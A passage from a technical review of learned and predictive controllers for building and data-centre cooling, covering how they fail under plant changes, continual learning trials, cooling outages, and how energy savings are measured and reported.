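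An ensemble has the same limitation, because trained networks produce the same outputs for the same inputs even if the plant has changed. Both methods can detect record heat or an unusual combination of readings, although the ensemble in Ding and colleagues' tests missed most large errors in Pittsburgh in July. Neither can detect a change that leaves the readings and commands looking familiar. After such a change, all the networks make the same error with high confidence.

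Engineers can catch many of these errors by comparing each prediction with later sensor readings. In the recalibration example, the gap would be about 2°F within 15 minutes. If normal errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the average of four errors would have a standard deviation of 0.25°F, so a shift of 2°F would be unmistakable. Large errors in buildings come in runs, however, so an alarm needs more time or a higher threshold than this calculation suggests. The alarm also sounds only after the water has begun to overheat.

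Checking a model's predictions does not reveal drift in the master sensor if the model learned from that sensor. Luo and colleagues exposed the drift by plotting the master sensor's readings against those from a chiller's own sensor when only that chiller was running, because the two sensors then measure nearly the same water. A gap between the readings does not show which sensor is wrong, and a small gap may be real because the sensors are in different places. Automatic checks caught many data faults during the trials, but staff discovered others only by watching the plant closely or because BCOOLER had lost control of it.

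### New servers and new temperature limits

Data-centre operators know about some changes in advance, such as new servers or a tenant's new temperature limit. Li and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University designed DCoPilot for these cases. They train separate agents in simulation for a range of server numbers and temperature limits, using a reward formula written by a language model. They then train a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, to reproduce the behaviour of all the agents. The hypernetwork immediately produces a policy to match a new number of servers and a new limit.

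The table compares DCoPilot with two other methods in a simulated server room. A lower power usage effectiveness (PUE) means less is spent on cooling and other overheads for each unit of energy the computers use.

| Controller | Average error with new limits | Average error with new server numbers | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID loop written by a language model | 0.43°C | 0.38°C | 1.75 |
| Language model choosing each action | 0.33°C | 7.24°C | 1.60 |
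| DCoPilot | 0.43°C | 0.38°C | 1.63 |

The language model that chose actions directly had the smallest error when the limits changed, but by far the largest when the number of servers changed. Good performance under one kind of change is therefore weak evidence of good performance under another. The language model's low PUE does not count in its favour, because it let the room overheat. DCoPilot used less energy than the PID loop but held the temperature no better.

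Li and colleagues also simulated 40 days of operation, with a new temperature limit on day 14 and new servers on day 28. A conventional learned agent needed ten days of online retraining after each change, and the room's average departure from its limits reached 4°C. With DCoPilot, it stayed below 0.1°C. The comparison puts the conventional agent at a disadvantage, because an operator could have run the existing controller during those ten days or first retrained the agent in the simulator, where training agents for eight combinations of servers and limits took only about eight minutes.

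DCoPilot also needs any change specified as an input, so it cannot detect a fouled coil or a drifting sensor. It interpolates between the cases in its training, does not cover changes to the layout of the cooling system, and does not guarantee staying within the limits. All the evidence comes from simulation.

### How fixed rules and predictive control fail

Fixed rules fail more predictably than learned policies. A rule that calls for 6°C water when it is 30°C outdoors still calls for it at 40°C, even if the plant can no longer produce it. If a neural network's training data stop at 35°C, its output at 40°C could be almost anything. The rule may waste energy or provide too little cooling, but an engineer can tell from reading it what it will do.

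Good rules also respond to measured results, not just calculations. ASHRAE's rule of starting another chiller when the supply water stays too warm works even if nobody knows that a chiller is fouled. In the DCoPilot experiment, the PID loop handled extra servers in the same way, by cooling harder as the room warmed. But feedback depends on accurate sensors. If a thermometer reads 2°F too low, a fixed rule keeps the water 2°F too warm, as a learned controller would. A faulty humidity sensor can also cause a rule for changing modes to start free cooling on a day that is too humid for it.

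*ADAPT* notes that MPC is sensitive to errors in its model and forecasts. If its equations still put a fouled chiller's capacity at 500 kW, it will plan to meet a 480 kW load with that chiller alone, just as the learned policy would. However, physical equations tend to extrapolate to new weather better than a neural network, as long as the equipment curves remain valid.

Many MPC systems also correct each forecast by adding the latest prediction error. After the sensor recalibration, such a controller would predict 45°F, measure 47°F, add 2°F to its next prediction and lower the setpoint to 45°F. A learned controller that predicts temperatures, such as BCOOLER, could use the same correction. A policy network that outputs actions directly makes no prediction to correct, so engineers would have to build a separate model to check it.

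### Minutes in a server room, hours in an office

How much harm a wrong decision can do depends on how fast the space heats up. If a room gains heat at a rate P, the cooling removes Q, and warming the contents by one degree takes C, then the time to warm by ΔT is

t = C·ΔT / (P − Q)

Suppose a server rack and the air around it store 260 kJ per degree, roughly the figure for 500 kg of steel and 10 cubic metres of air. If cooling stops completely, an 8 kW rack warms by 10°C in about five and a half minutes, and a 30 kW rack in less than a minute and a half. If the racks lose only a fifth of their cooling, the same rise takes about 27 and 7 minutes respectively. In practice, the air heats up before the metal does, which shortens these times, while cold water in the pipes lengthens them if the pumps and fans keep running.

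Li and colleagues cite a projection that average rack power will rise from 8 to 30 kW by 2027, and warn that dense AI halls leave less time to respond. A controller that decides every five minutes could miss an entire emergency in such a hall, so local control loops and alarms have to react faster than the learned policy.

Operators have far more time to respond in an office. If an office stores 0.05 kWh of heat per square metre for each degree it warms, and gains 50 W per square metre from people, equipment and sunshine, it warms by about 1°C an hour without cooling. An operator who notices the fault after an hour can still act before the rooms become very uncomfortable, although a hospital ward can tolerate less warming than an office.

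When cooling cannot return quickly, the remaining option is to reduce P. A faulty backup power supply stopped all the chillers and water pumps in the data centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), so staff shut down computers to reduce the heat until power and cooling returned. The laboratory's report describes an electrical fault and mentions no learned controller.

### Recent cooling failures

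The November 2025 failure at CyrusOne's data centre came from human error and involved no learned controller. Several chillers eventually failed, and temperatures rose above 100°F (38°C), according to Particle.news' *CyrusOne Adds Backup Cooling After CME Trading Outage*. With CME's markets halted, clearing firms, which handle trades for others, had to turn clients away (Clancy, 2025, *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients*). CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because early information pointed to a short outage. After the outage, Goldman Sachs paused a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne, according to Energy Connects.

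People also caused the October 2023 failure at an Equinix data centre in Singapore. Li and colleagues report that someone misconfigured the chilled-water system during a planned upgrade, and that the site then overheated, disrupting banking services.

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) failure in Tokyo in 2019 began in conventional control software, and AWS did not mention a learned policy. Computer Business Review (2019) quotes the company's explanation that a bug flooded the system with messages and made it unresponsive while control was passing from one computer to another. Operators could see little of the cooling system's condition and had to inspect and reset equipment by hand. The heat and loss of power destroyed some hardware. Such handovers are rare, so a controller's normal operating data would hardly cover them.

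Google's cooling failure in London on 19 July 2022 is closer to the record heatwave discussed above. ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures* reports that several redundant cooling systems failed at once in extreme heat, and that engineers shut down part of the site that evening to protect the machines. Google was using learned controllers in some data centres by then, but the incident report quoted in the article attributes the incident to equipment failures and the weather, and does not establish whether a learned controller was running at this site.

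Heat also contributed to a failure at Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England, in June 2026. Its data-centre chillers stopped during record temperatures, and the hospital had to move some appointments and procedures (ServerNews, *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте*, 2026). There is no indication in that account that a learned controller was involved.

The cause of an AWS failure in northern Virginia in May 2026 is less clear. The Stack reports that overheating led to a loss of power and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halted trading. Cooling took more than 20 hours to return to its earlier level, according to *AWS Outage May 2026* (2026) by SingleStore, a database company. SingleStore rules out a software bug or misconfiguration, but The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* notes that Amazon had not explained why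 the cooling fell behind. AWS's public list of incident summaries still had no entry for the event in July 2026, so outsiders could not tell whether any control software had played a part.

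## Learning that continues in the live building

After a chiller fouls or a technician recalibrates a sensor, a frozen policy repeats the same error until someone retrains it. A controller that keeps learning can correct itself, because every command and its result become new training data. But it may have to try a setting on equipment people depend on to learn what that setting does. Its behaviour can also change after the tests an owner relied on to approve it. Learning from faulty readings can leave its policy worse long after the repair, whereas a frozen policy is affected only while the fault lasts.

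### Forgetting last winter

In *Adapting to Change*, Raisch, Langtry and colleagues (2025) studied how to update models that predict a house's indoor temperature as the seasons change and as the house itself changes, for example through new insulation or different occupants. No real dataset covered enough houses going through such changes, so they simulated five years of data for eight houses and seven years for another 40.

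A model fitted in its first few months has data from only part of the year. If it then trains only on July's readings, it can lose what it learned in January, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old records into the training prevents this, but if the owner insulates the house in spring, the January records no longer match the house. One research group's method improved accuracy by 28.1 per cent over a model that was not updated after its initial fitting, and by 34.9 per cent when the houses changed.

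These are gains in prediction, which do not always lead to better control. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an agent that cut heating energy in a simulated office by 5 to 12 per cent under varied weather, occupancy and setpoints. It saved energy whether or not it kept learning, so some changes are mild enough for a fixed policy to handle.

### Three hours of random fan speeds

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, describe an experiment in which a program varied the fans and water valves of a working Google data centre at random for three hours. The server floor had many dozens of air handlers, each with one fan speed and one valve opening to set. Every 30 seconds, the program changed each setting by a random step:

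new setting = max(lowest, min(highest, old setting + v)), with v drawn evenly from −d to d

The team based the lowest and highest values on the floor's past operation, and limited each change to d because large changes can wear out the hardware. If a fan may run at 40 to 60 per cent and d is 2 points, a fan at 59 per cent can go anywhere from 57 to 60 in the next step. These limits apply to the commands and do not guarantee the resulting temperatures, so the servers must be able to tolerate any combination of commands within the range. Where no records exist, the team suggests starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

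The program began with a model that predicted no change, then fitted a linear model to the measured responses. From then on, model predictive control (MPC) planned the settings of all the air handlers together every 30 seconds. The paper calls the system reinforcement learning because it learned its model from its own experiments, but no learned policy chose the actions.

Lazic and colleagues ran the same MPC with three models, each for about a day, to find out whether the exploration was worthwhile. The cost in the table is a combined score for fan power and water use. The middle column includes only the 77 to 88 per cent of readings in which temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

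| Data used to fit the model | Cost near the targets | Cost overall |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 110.2 | 115.9 |
| A week of records from the existing PID loops | 117.9 | 116.6 |
| Three hours of always taking the action that looked best | 140.4 | 139.9 |

Three hours of exploration gave a slightly better model than a week of old records, although the overall cost was almost the same. The controller using the old records also held the temperature and pressure less accurately. The third controller did much worse. It had the same three hours on the live floor, but it never varied the settings to learn from them. The incoming water was warmer on the day it ran, which raises the cost, but it also did worse at similar water temperatures and server loads.

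The team estimates that its approach could save about 9 per cent of the server floor's cooling costs. This rough figure comes from comparing short runs of MPC with a week of the existing loops, which were cheaper than MPC when the water was cool and the servers lightly loaded. The approach also took less time to set up than the weeks engineers usually need to configure and test the cooling of a new floor.

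After the exploration, the program updated its model only with examples whose prediction error was more than twice the normal size. Otherwise, data from long periods of steady operation would have outweighed the more informative examples. A broken sensor also produces large errors, so this rule alone would tend to select faulty readings. The team reduced this risk for the cold-aisle temperatures and air pressures by using the median of neighbouring sensors.

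### A cold start in Indiana

In early 2025, a research team let a learning controller run the heating of an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana. The detached 1920s house has 208 square metres of floor space and a heat pump with electric backup. The occupants wanted 20°C during the day and 18°C from midnight to six. The team had tested MPC in the same house two years earlier. Each controller ran for about a month and yielded 23 usable days of data.

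Both controllers planned 24 hours ahead with a simple thermal model and sent the thermostat a new setpoint every hour. The MPC's model stayed fixed, while the learning controller normally updated its model every midnight, along with the weights that balanced comfort against electricity use.

Before the trial, the team trained the learning controller to imitate the existing one, using records from November 2023. They chose the version that imitated the existing controller's heating most closely. Some other versions predicted the indoor temperature better but badly underestimated the effect of heating. The chosen version's weight on reaching the desired temperature was still close to zero, so it let the house get cold.

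On the first day, the team had the controller update every two hours, and the weight rose from about zero to one. An occupant reported discomfort on the second day. A fixed rule blocked any setpoint below 17°C, even while the controller's weights were wrong. The controller adapted within one or two days, but most of its parameters were still changing when the trial ended. The results therefore come from a series of slightly different controllers, the last of which had hardly been tested.

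The occupants reported discomfort twice more in mid-February. Both times the house was at 18°C, the temperature they had said they preferred for that hour, so a recorded preference is evidently an imperfect guide to comfort too.

### How much came from a cooler house

In the team's first analysis, reinforcement learning saved 22 per cent of the heating energy and MPC saved 20 per cent. Adjusted for indoor temperature, the savings were 7.3 per cent for reinforcement learning and 12.7 per cent for MPC. A revised analysis gives slightly different figures but the same pattern. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

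| | Normal operation | Reinforcement learning | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 20.9% (2.6–38.4) | 18.1% (4.4–30.9) |
| Saving, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 8.0% (4.1–11.9) | 11.3% (7.3–15.2) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 18.3°C | 19.1°C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 13.5% | 9.9% |

The team fitted a straight line to each controller's daily energy use:

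daily energy ≈ β·(x − x₀)

The saving is one minus the ratio of the controller's β to the β of normal operation. In the first row, x is the outdoor temperature, so the saving includes all the energy the controller saves by letting the house cool. In the second row, x is the outdoor temperature minus the indoor temperature, which excludes that energy.

The second set of lines also gives a rough breakdown of the savings. On a day that averages 0°C, the house would use about 51.6 kWh under normal operation. Keeping it at 18.3°C instead of 19.9°C would cut this to about 43.5 kWh with no improvement in control, and the learning controller would use about 40 kWh. Roughly 70 per cent of the learning controller's saving therefore came from keeping the house colder, compared with a little over 40 per cent for MPC.

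The evidence that both controllers saved energy is fairly good, but it does not show which was better. The controllers ran in different winters, and neither difference between them was statistically significant. After adjustment for indoor temperature, the plausible range runs from a 2-point advantage for reinforcement learning to a 9-point advantage for MPC.

Setting up the learning controller in another house would take an estimated six engineer-days, compared with nine for MPC. The learning controller lost about seven days of operation to five failures in the connection to the thermostat or in the measurement system, and each repair took a student between half a day and two days. The MPC had also needed about ten days of maintenance. In the United States, a single engineer-day can cost more than $1,000, as much as several years of energy savings in a typical home, so neither method is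 yet cheap enough for ordinary houses.

### A house that cools in the sun

The learning controller used a resistance-capacitance model of the house, similar to those of the Zurich office:

C·dT/dt = (Tₘ − T)/Rₘ + (Tₒ − T)/Rₒ + heating + A·S

T and Tₒ are again the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and C is the thermal mass. Tₘ is the temperature of the building's heavy materials, and A is the effective area through which sunshine of strength S warms the house.

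A can't be negative in a real house, but the controller's estimate started near zero and drifted below it during the month. The model therefore predicted that sunshine would cool the house. For example, with A at −1 square metre and C at 4.8 kWh per degree, sunshine of 0.5 kW per square metre would lower the predicted temperature by about 0.1°C an hour.

One likely cause is that the controller did not explore. It always took the action that looked best, as the worst of the three controllers at Google did, so its data did little to separate the effects of sunshine, heating and outdoor temperature. Other estimates were doubtful too. The initial model put the heavy materials at 26°C in a house kept at about 20°C, and its estimate of the house's thermal resistance to the outdoors was only about half the MPC's. In the model, too much heat from the walls partly offset too much heat loss to the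 outside.

The controller still saved energy. The team credits the physical structure of the model, which kept its predictions reasonable despite the wrong solar estimate. The trial also ended in February, before stronger spring sunshine could make the error matter more. Requiring A to be zero or more would have prevented this error.

The team also suspects a mismatch between two temperature sensors. The controller learned from a sensor in the duct that returns air to the heat pump, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere and accepted setpoints only in half-degree steps. The thermostat often stopped the heating once the air around it was warm enough, even if the air in the duct was still below the planned temperature. The heat pump then used less electricity than planned, so the learning data misrepresented the effects of the controller's actions.

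### The command that never arrived

Suppose the house is at 18°C and the controller requests 20°C, but the message never reaches the thermostat, so the house stays at 18°C. With a fixed MPC, the house misses an hour of heating, then the controller measures the temperature and tries again. A learning controller that records the request as carried out also stores an example in which heating produced no warmth, and trains on it at midnight.

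Suppose the controller requests the same amount of heat in each of eight hours of the day, and three of the requests get lost. A model fitted to those eight hours would estimate the warming from each unit of heat at five-eighths of its true value. The controller would then calculate that it needs 60 per cent more heat for the same rise in temperature, and might start heating far too early the next morning. One nightly update usually moves the model only part of the way towards such a fit, but the error remains after the connection is working again.

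The remedy is to read the setpoint back from the thermostat after sending it. If the two differ, the software leaves that hour out of the training data. The Indiana team recommends such a check. The check confirms only that the thermostat received the setpoint, so a tripped heat pump could still produce a false example. Comparing measured electricity use with planned use would catch many of those cases.

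### Advice without control

Ali and colleagues' hotel system is more cautious. When its designers described it in November 2026, it had not yet controlled the building. Since 19 September, a frozen policy had run in shadow mode on 104 air handlers and room units, calculating a valve position for each one every five minutes while the existing controller ran the valves. Only one program can send commands to the building management system, and it does so only for units that staff have marked as live.

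Shadow mode has already exposed several problems. In 23 per cent of readings from the room units, the fan was off, although it had always been on in the training records. The policy's advice for these units also jumped between extremes. The team could not assess energy use because the energy meter was broken. However, the policy did generally advise opening the valves further when rooms were warmer.

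The main limitation is that the effects of the policy's advice can't be observed unless the advice is followed. If the policy recommends closing a valve in a warm room, the existing controller keeps cooling, and the policy's next decision starts from a comfortable room. Errors therefore cannot build up as they would under real control. The speed limit also hides some disagreement between the policy and the existing controller. Even if the policy's raw output is far away, the limit keeps each recommendation within 10 percentage points of the valve's last actual position, which the existing controller chose.

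### Nightly updates and rollback

A second version of the policy is designed to learn every night on a small computer in the hotel. It no longer uses the simulator built from the hotel's log. Each update has four steps:

1. During the day, the software records each unit's state, the command that the equipment carried out, and the result.
2. At two in the morning, the program makes up to 10,000 small updates, using a mixture of new and old records. A penalty keeps the candidate policy close to the deployed one.
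3. The program scores the candidate on Sundays that it left out of the training data.
4. If the candidate passes, its file replaces the current policy between two decisions. Staff can undo this by copying the old file back.

Some scores measure how much the candidate differs from the existing controller and whether its larger differences make physical sense, such as more cooling for a warm room. Another compares the candidate's value estimates with the returns recorded afterwards. If the average error exceeds 5, the program ignores all scores that rely on those estimates. These tests can rule out an obviously bad policy, but they cannot measure how warm the rooms would get under a good one. Sundays may also be unrepresentative, for instance if conferences fill the hotel on weekdays.

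For the first four weeks, the penalty keeps the policy close to the original version, and the team requires the typical difference in valve position to stay within 5 percentage points. The team has not yet published the results. If the penalty later compares the policy with the most recently promoted version instead, it will limit how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move from the original. A policy that moves a valve by 3 points at each promotion could be 30 points from the original after ten promotions.

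Restoring an old file also does not remove the data that produced the bad policy. If a faulty sensor caused the problem, training on the same records the next night could reproduce it. Staff therefore have to find and exclude those records before training resumes.

Some limits stay fixed whatever the policy learns. A valve can still move no more than 10 percentage points every five minutes, so closing a fully open one takes at least 50 minutes. Other rules suppress very small or frequent movements. A unit also returns to shadow mode automatically when its measured violation rate reaches 60 per cent. That threshold is very lenient, since a unit could be in violation more than half the time without returning to shadow mode.

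Ali and colleagues also built a temperature forecaster that learns every five minutes. It rejects impossible readings and limits how far any single reading can change the model. In a replay of hotel records, it recovered from three false temperature spikes of 3 to 5°C within 45 minutes. It is more vulnerable to lasting faults, because a sensor that reads 2°C too high for a week would cause 2,016 small updates in the wrong direction, all within the permitted range. The forecasts do not yet affect the valves, so this is a relatively safe place to test continuous learning.

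### What an operator can check

A controller can stay frozen, retrain at intervals or learn continuously. Luo and colleagues retrained BCOOLER daily, and the hotel's second version would also update nightly. The Indiana controller normally updated once a day too, but each update took effect without a separate test, so for an operator it counts as continuous learning.

| | Frozen | Retrained and tested at intervals | Learning continuously |
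|---|---|---|---|
| Before it takes control | Test the exact policy that will run | Test each new version before release | Test the starting policy, the update method and the fixed limits |
| After an incident | Replay the policy on the recorded readings | Replay the version in use at the time | Replay it only if the software saved the policy at that moment |
| After a sensor fault | Repair the sensor; the policy is unchanged | Remove the bad data before the next training run | Repair the sensor, restore an earlier policy and remove the bad data |
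| After a change in the plant | Retrain the policy | Wait for the next version or bring it forward | Check that the updates are correcting the error |

A frozen policy is the easiest to check, but its approval means less as the plant changes. Retraining at intervals keeps the policy more current and lets the operator choose how much testing each version gets. Nightly releases leave little time for testing. A month in shadow mode could test one frozen policy for 30 days or 30 nightly versions for a day each, and a single day is unlikely to include a heatwave or a chiller failure. If the plant changes over months, monthly or seasonal updates would leave time to test each version properly. The operator could still retrain early after equipment is repaired or replaced, with the existing controller running the plant until the new version is ready.

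## How much the controllers save and how that is measured

An owner can measure how much energy a building used under a learned controller, but not how much it would have used under the old one on the same days. The saving is the difference between the two:

saving = estimated use under the existing controller − measured use

A controller's saving is the energy the building would have used without it, minus the energy the building used with it. Only the second amount comes from a meter. Khabbazi and colleagues point out that an ideal comparison needs two identical buildings side by side, or one building inside a chamber that can repeat the same weather. Almost no researchers have either, so they estimate the first amount from other days or from a model. The error in that estimate can be as large as the saving.

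### Other days, or a model

Alternating the controllers daily, as in the Trane trials, evens out the effect of the weather but works less well in heavy buildings, where one day's control affects the next day's energy use. Suppose a building needs 500 kWh of heat a day, and its walls and floors store 50 kWh for each degree. The learned controller lets them cool by one degree on its day, and the existing controller warms them up again the next day. The first day takes 450 kWh and the second 550 kWh. The comparison shows a saving of 18 per cent, although the two days together took the usual 1,000 kWh.

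Discarding the first hours of data after each switch removes this error only if the building settles within those hours. Water loops may settle that quickly, but concrete floors can take days. Longer blocks reduce the error but make the weather less likely to match between blocks.

Researchers can also adjust for the weather after the experiment. Guo and colleagues ran fixed rules for 22 days and a learned controller for nine in their Berkeley test office. They fitted a line to each controller's daily energy use against outdoor temperature, then estimated what each would have used on the days the other ran. Heated mannequins and lights followed fixed schedules, so little besides the weather changed. In an occupied building, a holiday or a conference could also affect the result.

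A third option is to model the existing controller's energy use. Khabbazi and colleagues warn that such models often have errors as large as the 10 to 20 per cent that advanced control typically saves. Researchers also tune many of these models by hand, and may unintentionally make the old controller look worse than it was.

Ali and colleagues built a statistical baseline for a second hotel, with 545 rooms. It predicts daily cooling energy mainly from the dew point and from how far the day's average temperature exceeds 20.25°C. Over 46 days under ordinary control, the predicted total was within 0.07 per cent of the measured one. Typical daily errors were 9 to 13 per cent, but they mostly cancelled out in the total. Over a different 43 days, the total was off by almost 8 per cent because the hotel had begun to use more energy in similar weather. An error that large could hide a real saving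 or make one appear where there was none.

### How long a trial has to run

To plan their first live trial, Ali and colleagues used a formula from ASHRAE's Guideline 14, which deals with measuring savings. Leaving out a small correction, it is:

relative uncertainty ≈ 1.26·t·CV·√(n / (n′·m)) / F

F is the saving as a fraction of normal use, and m is the number of days under the new controller. CV is the baseline model's typical daily error, here 8.6 per cent of average use. The factor t sets the confidence level and is about 1 for 68 per cent. The baseline record has n days, but errors on neighbouring days resemble each other, so it contains only as much information as n′ independent days. The team assumed a correlation of 0.7, which makes 365 days equivalent to about 64 independent days.

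Under these assumptions, it takes about four weeks to measure a 10 per cent saving with a relative uncertainty of 50 per cent at 68 per cent confidence. The true saving is then probably between 5 and 15 per cent, with about one chance in three that it lies outside that range. A 95 per cent confidence interval stops including zero at roughly this point, so a much shorter trial could not reliably distinguish a 10 per cent saving from none. Measuring a 5 per cent saving with the same relative uncertainty takes about four months, because halving the saving quadruples the time.

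The length of trial needed depends on how accurate the baseline is. With a daily error of 13.1 per cent, the worst in the hotel's tests, the trial would need about nine weeks instead of four. The formula also covers only random errors. If the hotel's energy use shifts for an unrelated reason, a longer trial makes the savings estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error caused by the shift. The planned trial alternates controllers by day, which helps because both would operate under the changed conditions.

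Many published tests are far shorter than this. Of the 198 field tests whose length Khabbazi and colleagues could determine, 82 lasted less than a week and only 59 lasted a month or more.

### What 104 field papers add up to

A 2025 review covers 104 papers with 206 field tests of model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning. Only 16 of the papers tested reinforcement learning, so its averages mostly describe MPC. The review weights each test by its duration, so a year-long test counts 52 times as much as a week-long one.

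The table shows how the average energy saving varied with the test method. The second comparison includes only tests with a measured baseline, and the third includes only those that also covered a whole building or a large part of one.

| Type of test | Homes | Commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Measured baseline | 23% | 17% |
| Simulated baseline | 34% | 23% |
| Whole building | 23% | 13% |
| Part of a building | 25% | 27% |
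| Seven days or more | 22% | 15% |
| Less than seven days | 57% | 41% |

The less rigorous method gave the higher saving every time. However, some groups contain only four tests, and only one of the differences in the review was statistically significant, that between commercial buildings controlled in whole and those controlled in part.

Khabbazi and colleagues offer physical explanations for two of the gaps. If a controller lets one office cool down at night, heat flows in from the rooms next door, which then need more heating. A meter on the first office records the saving but not the extra heating. The storage effect described above distorts short tests, because the learned controller starts with warm walls and leaves them colder for the next controller.

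By these standards, 71 per cent of the papers used methods that may mislead. In the remaining tests, the controllers cut energy costs by an average of 16 per cent in homes (only 12 tests) and 13 per cent in commercial buildings (only 6 tests). These averages are weighted by test duration. Without the weighting they would be 23 and 21 per cent, so a few long tests strongly influence the results. Only nine papers in the review gave a confidence interval for their savings.

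The review does not average reinforcement learning separately, but its tables list the individual tests. These are the ones that lasted at least a week and had a measured baseline:

| Building | Days | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Three-storey mixed-use building, Nashville | 365 | 13.1–14.3% |
| Two chiller plants, United States (the Trane trials) | 90 | 9–13% |
| Single-storey office building, Pittsburgh | 78 | 16.7% |
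| School, Granada (with MPC) | 43 | 33% |
| University office, Syracuse (with MPC) | 25–27 | 18–38.6% |
| Conference room, Pittsburgh | 21 | 16.7% |
| University office, Singapore | 10 | 14% |
| Test office, Berkeley | 7 | 0.6–39.6% (cost) |

In the three longest tests, the controllers saved between 9 and 17 per cent. Reported savings in two five-day tests were higher, at 35 per cent in Aachen and 27 per cent near Zurich. This is too little evidence for a reliable average, but it suggests that reinforcement learning saves about as much as MPC in long trials.

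### A review that finds 40 per cent

*AI-driven HVAC control optimisation for enhancing energy efficiency and indoor environmental quality* (Otoo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher average saving of 40 per cent. It reviews 143 journal papers on machine learning published between 2020 and 2025. By its count, only 8 of 130 studies tested a controller in a real building or on a testbed, so the average comes mostly from simulations.

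The review also combines percentages of different totals. One study cut fan power in hospital operating theatres by 36 per cent, another cut fan energy in a classroom by 51 per cent, and a third saved 9 per cent of heating and 6 per cent of cooling in a school. If fans use a fifth of a system's energy, halving their consumption saves a tenth of the total. An owner would do better to expect savings of about 13 to 16 per cent, possibly less, because researchers are less likely to publish a trial that saved nothing.

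Published figures for data centres are even harder to compare. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* examines 28 studies of control methods, of which 18 used only simulation and 5 used physical equipment or a working facility. An earlier review it cites found savings of 2 to 89 per cent for machine learning and 5 to 90 per cent for simple heuristics, so these ranges don't show which works better. None of the 28 studies accounted for water use, although a cooling tower can save electricity by evaporating more water. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so these counts are approximate.

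### Learned controllers against better rules

Savings also depend on how good the old controller was. In a research building, Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested a conventional controller, the rules in ASHRAE's Guideline 36, and a learned controller. The rules included "trim and respond", which keeps moving a setpoint in the energy-saving direction until enough rooms request more cooling. An earlier Oak Ridge report (2022) describes a test of Guideline 36 rules in a building with ten office zones.

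*Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control and reinforcement learning–based control* reports that, in field tests, the Guideline 36 rules cut average hourly energy use by 45 per cent compared with the conventional controller, and reinforcement learning cut it by 66 per cent. In a calibrated simulation of a full year, the reductions were 42 and 54 per cent. Reinforcement learning therefore used 38 per cent less energy than the Guideline 36 rules in the field and 21 per cent less over the simulated year. The yearly figure is probably the better guide, because the controllers could not be field-tested at the same time in one building.

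Published rules thus achieved over two-thirds of the learned controller's saving. The conventional baseline is still a fair one. *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)*, a field study of Guideline 36 in 17 projects, notes that existing buildings have been slow to adopt these rules, so many owners would be replacing something worse. But an owner choosing between new rules and a learned controller needs to know the difference in savings between the two.

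The Berkeley test had a weak baseline. Its fixed rules kept the chilled water at 6.7°C and the outdoor-air damper 20 per cent open throughout occupied hours, whatever the weather. On days that averaged below 24°C, the learned controller used 16.8 per cent less energy, largely by opening the damper fully to let in cool air. A common rule that opens the damper whenever the outdoor air is cool enough would probably have achieved much of the same saving. The 16.8 per cent figure excludes the three hotter days, when the outdoor air was too warm to help and the learned controller had almost no advantage.

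Comparing reinforcement learning with predictive control avoids the problem of a weak baseline, as long as both run in the same building. *Long-term experimental evaluation and comparison of advanced controls for HVAC systems* (2024), by Xuezheng Wang and Bing Dong, compares three methods over more than five months in a real testbed. Data-driven predictive control, a form of MPC whose model comes from the building's records, saved over 50 per cent compared with the baseline controller. Reinforcement learning saved 48 per cent, and differentiable predictive control, which trains a network through a model of the building as Boldocký and colleagues did, saved 30.6 per cent.

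The difference between the first two is too small to say which is better. Predictive control took minutes to reach each decision, while reinforcement learning, once trained for hours, took milliseconds. Predictive control also sometimes did worse because its room-level and system-level parts lacked information about each other. The absolute savings are less certain than the ranking. Khabbazi and colleagues list the same paper's savings as 18 to 38.6 per cent, from tests of 25 to 27 days in a university office. Because only one office was controlled, heat from neighbouring rooms could have inflated the savings of all three methods.

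### Ten thousand rooftop units

The largest published deployment mainly gives advice. *Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale* (Cui, Yap and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Amazon that covers more than 10,000 rooftop cooling units at over 200 sites. Every hour, it recommends the highest outdoor temperature and enthalpy (the heat content of air, including its moisture) at which a unit should still use outdoor air for cooling. Building operators review the recommendations and enter them by hand. The team had not automated this step because operators did not yet trust the algorithm, and because giving the software access to these setpoints would also have given it access to others that can disable a unit.

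Amazon did not publish the results from its live sites. In a test on one month of historical data from a single unit, the learned policy used 8 per cent less power than running without free cooling, but only 1.4 per cent less than following the ASHRAE standard. The paper's text gives the reduction as 5 per cent, which matches neither comparison. Cui and colleagues concede that the task does not strictly require reinforcement learning, since each hour's choice has no effect on the next.

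Google and Meta have reported that learned controllers directly control cooling in their own data centres, but operators' statements are not enough to count the buildings under learned control in 2026. Khabbazi and colleagues concluded in 2025 that neither MPC nor reinforcement learning was widely adopted. A few large companies use learned control at scale, but there is no sign that it is common in ordinary buildings.

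Language models are further from controlling equipment. In a 2026 review of 66 studies, cited by Ali and colleagues, Neubauer and colleagues consider the use of language models to run HVAC on their own to be still at the research stage. They support using the models alongside other controllers, for instance to help staff interpret data. Ali and colleagues plan a language-model agent that would sort alarms, write reports and help set up new sites, but would never control valves.

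### What installation costs

Only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed give any information about costs. Hardware is often cheap. One apartment in Shenzhen needed two smart sockets and two temperature sensors, which cost about $50 in total. An MPC system in a small commercial building in New York State used $975 of equipment and paid for itself in 13 heating months, although the researchers spent another $7,330 on instruments to measure the savings.

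Labour costs far more. The first MPC project in the Indiana house took 190 engineer-days, including 40 for work that every new house would need. The team later reduced its estimate for that work to nine days. An MPC project on two office floors in Berkeley took 239 person-days: 70 for preparation, 79 for the model, 30 for software and 60 for deployment.

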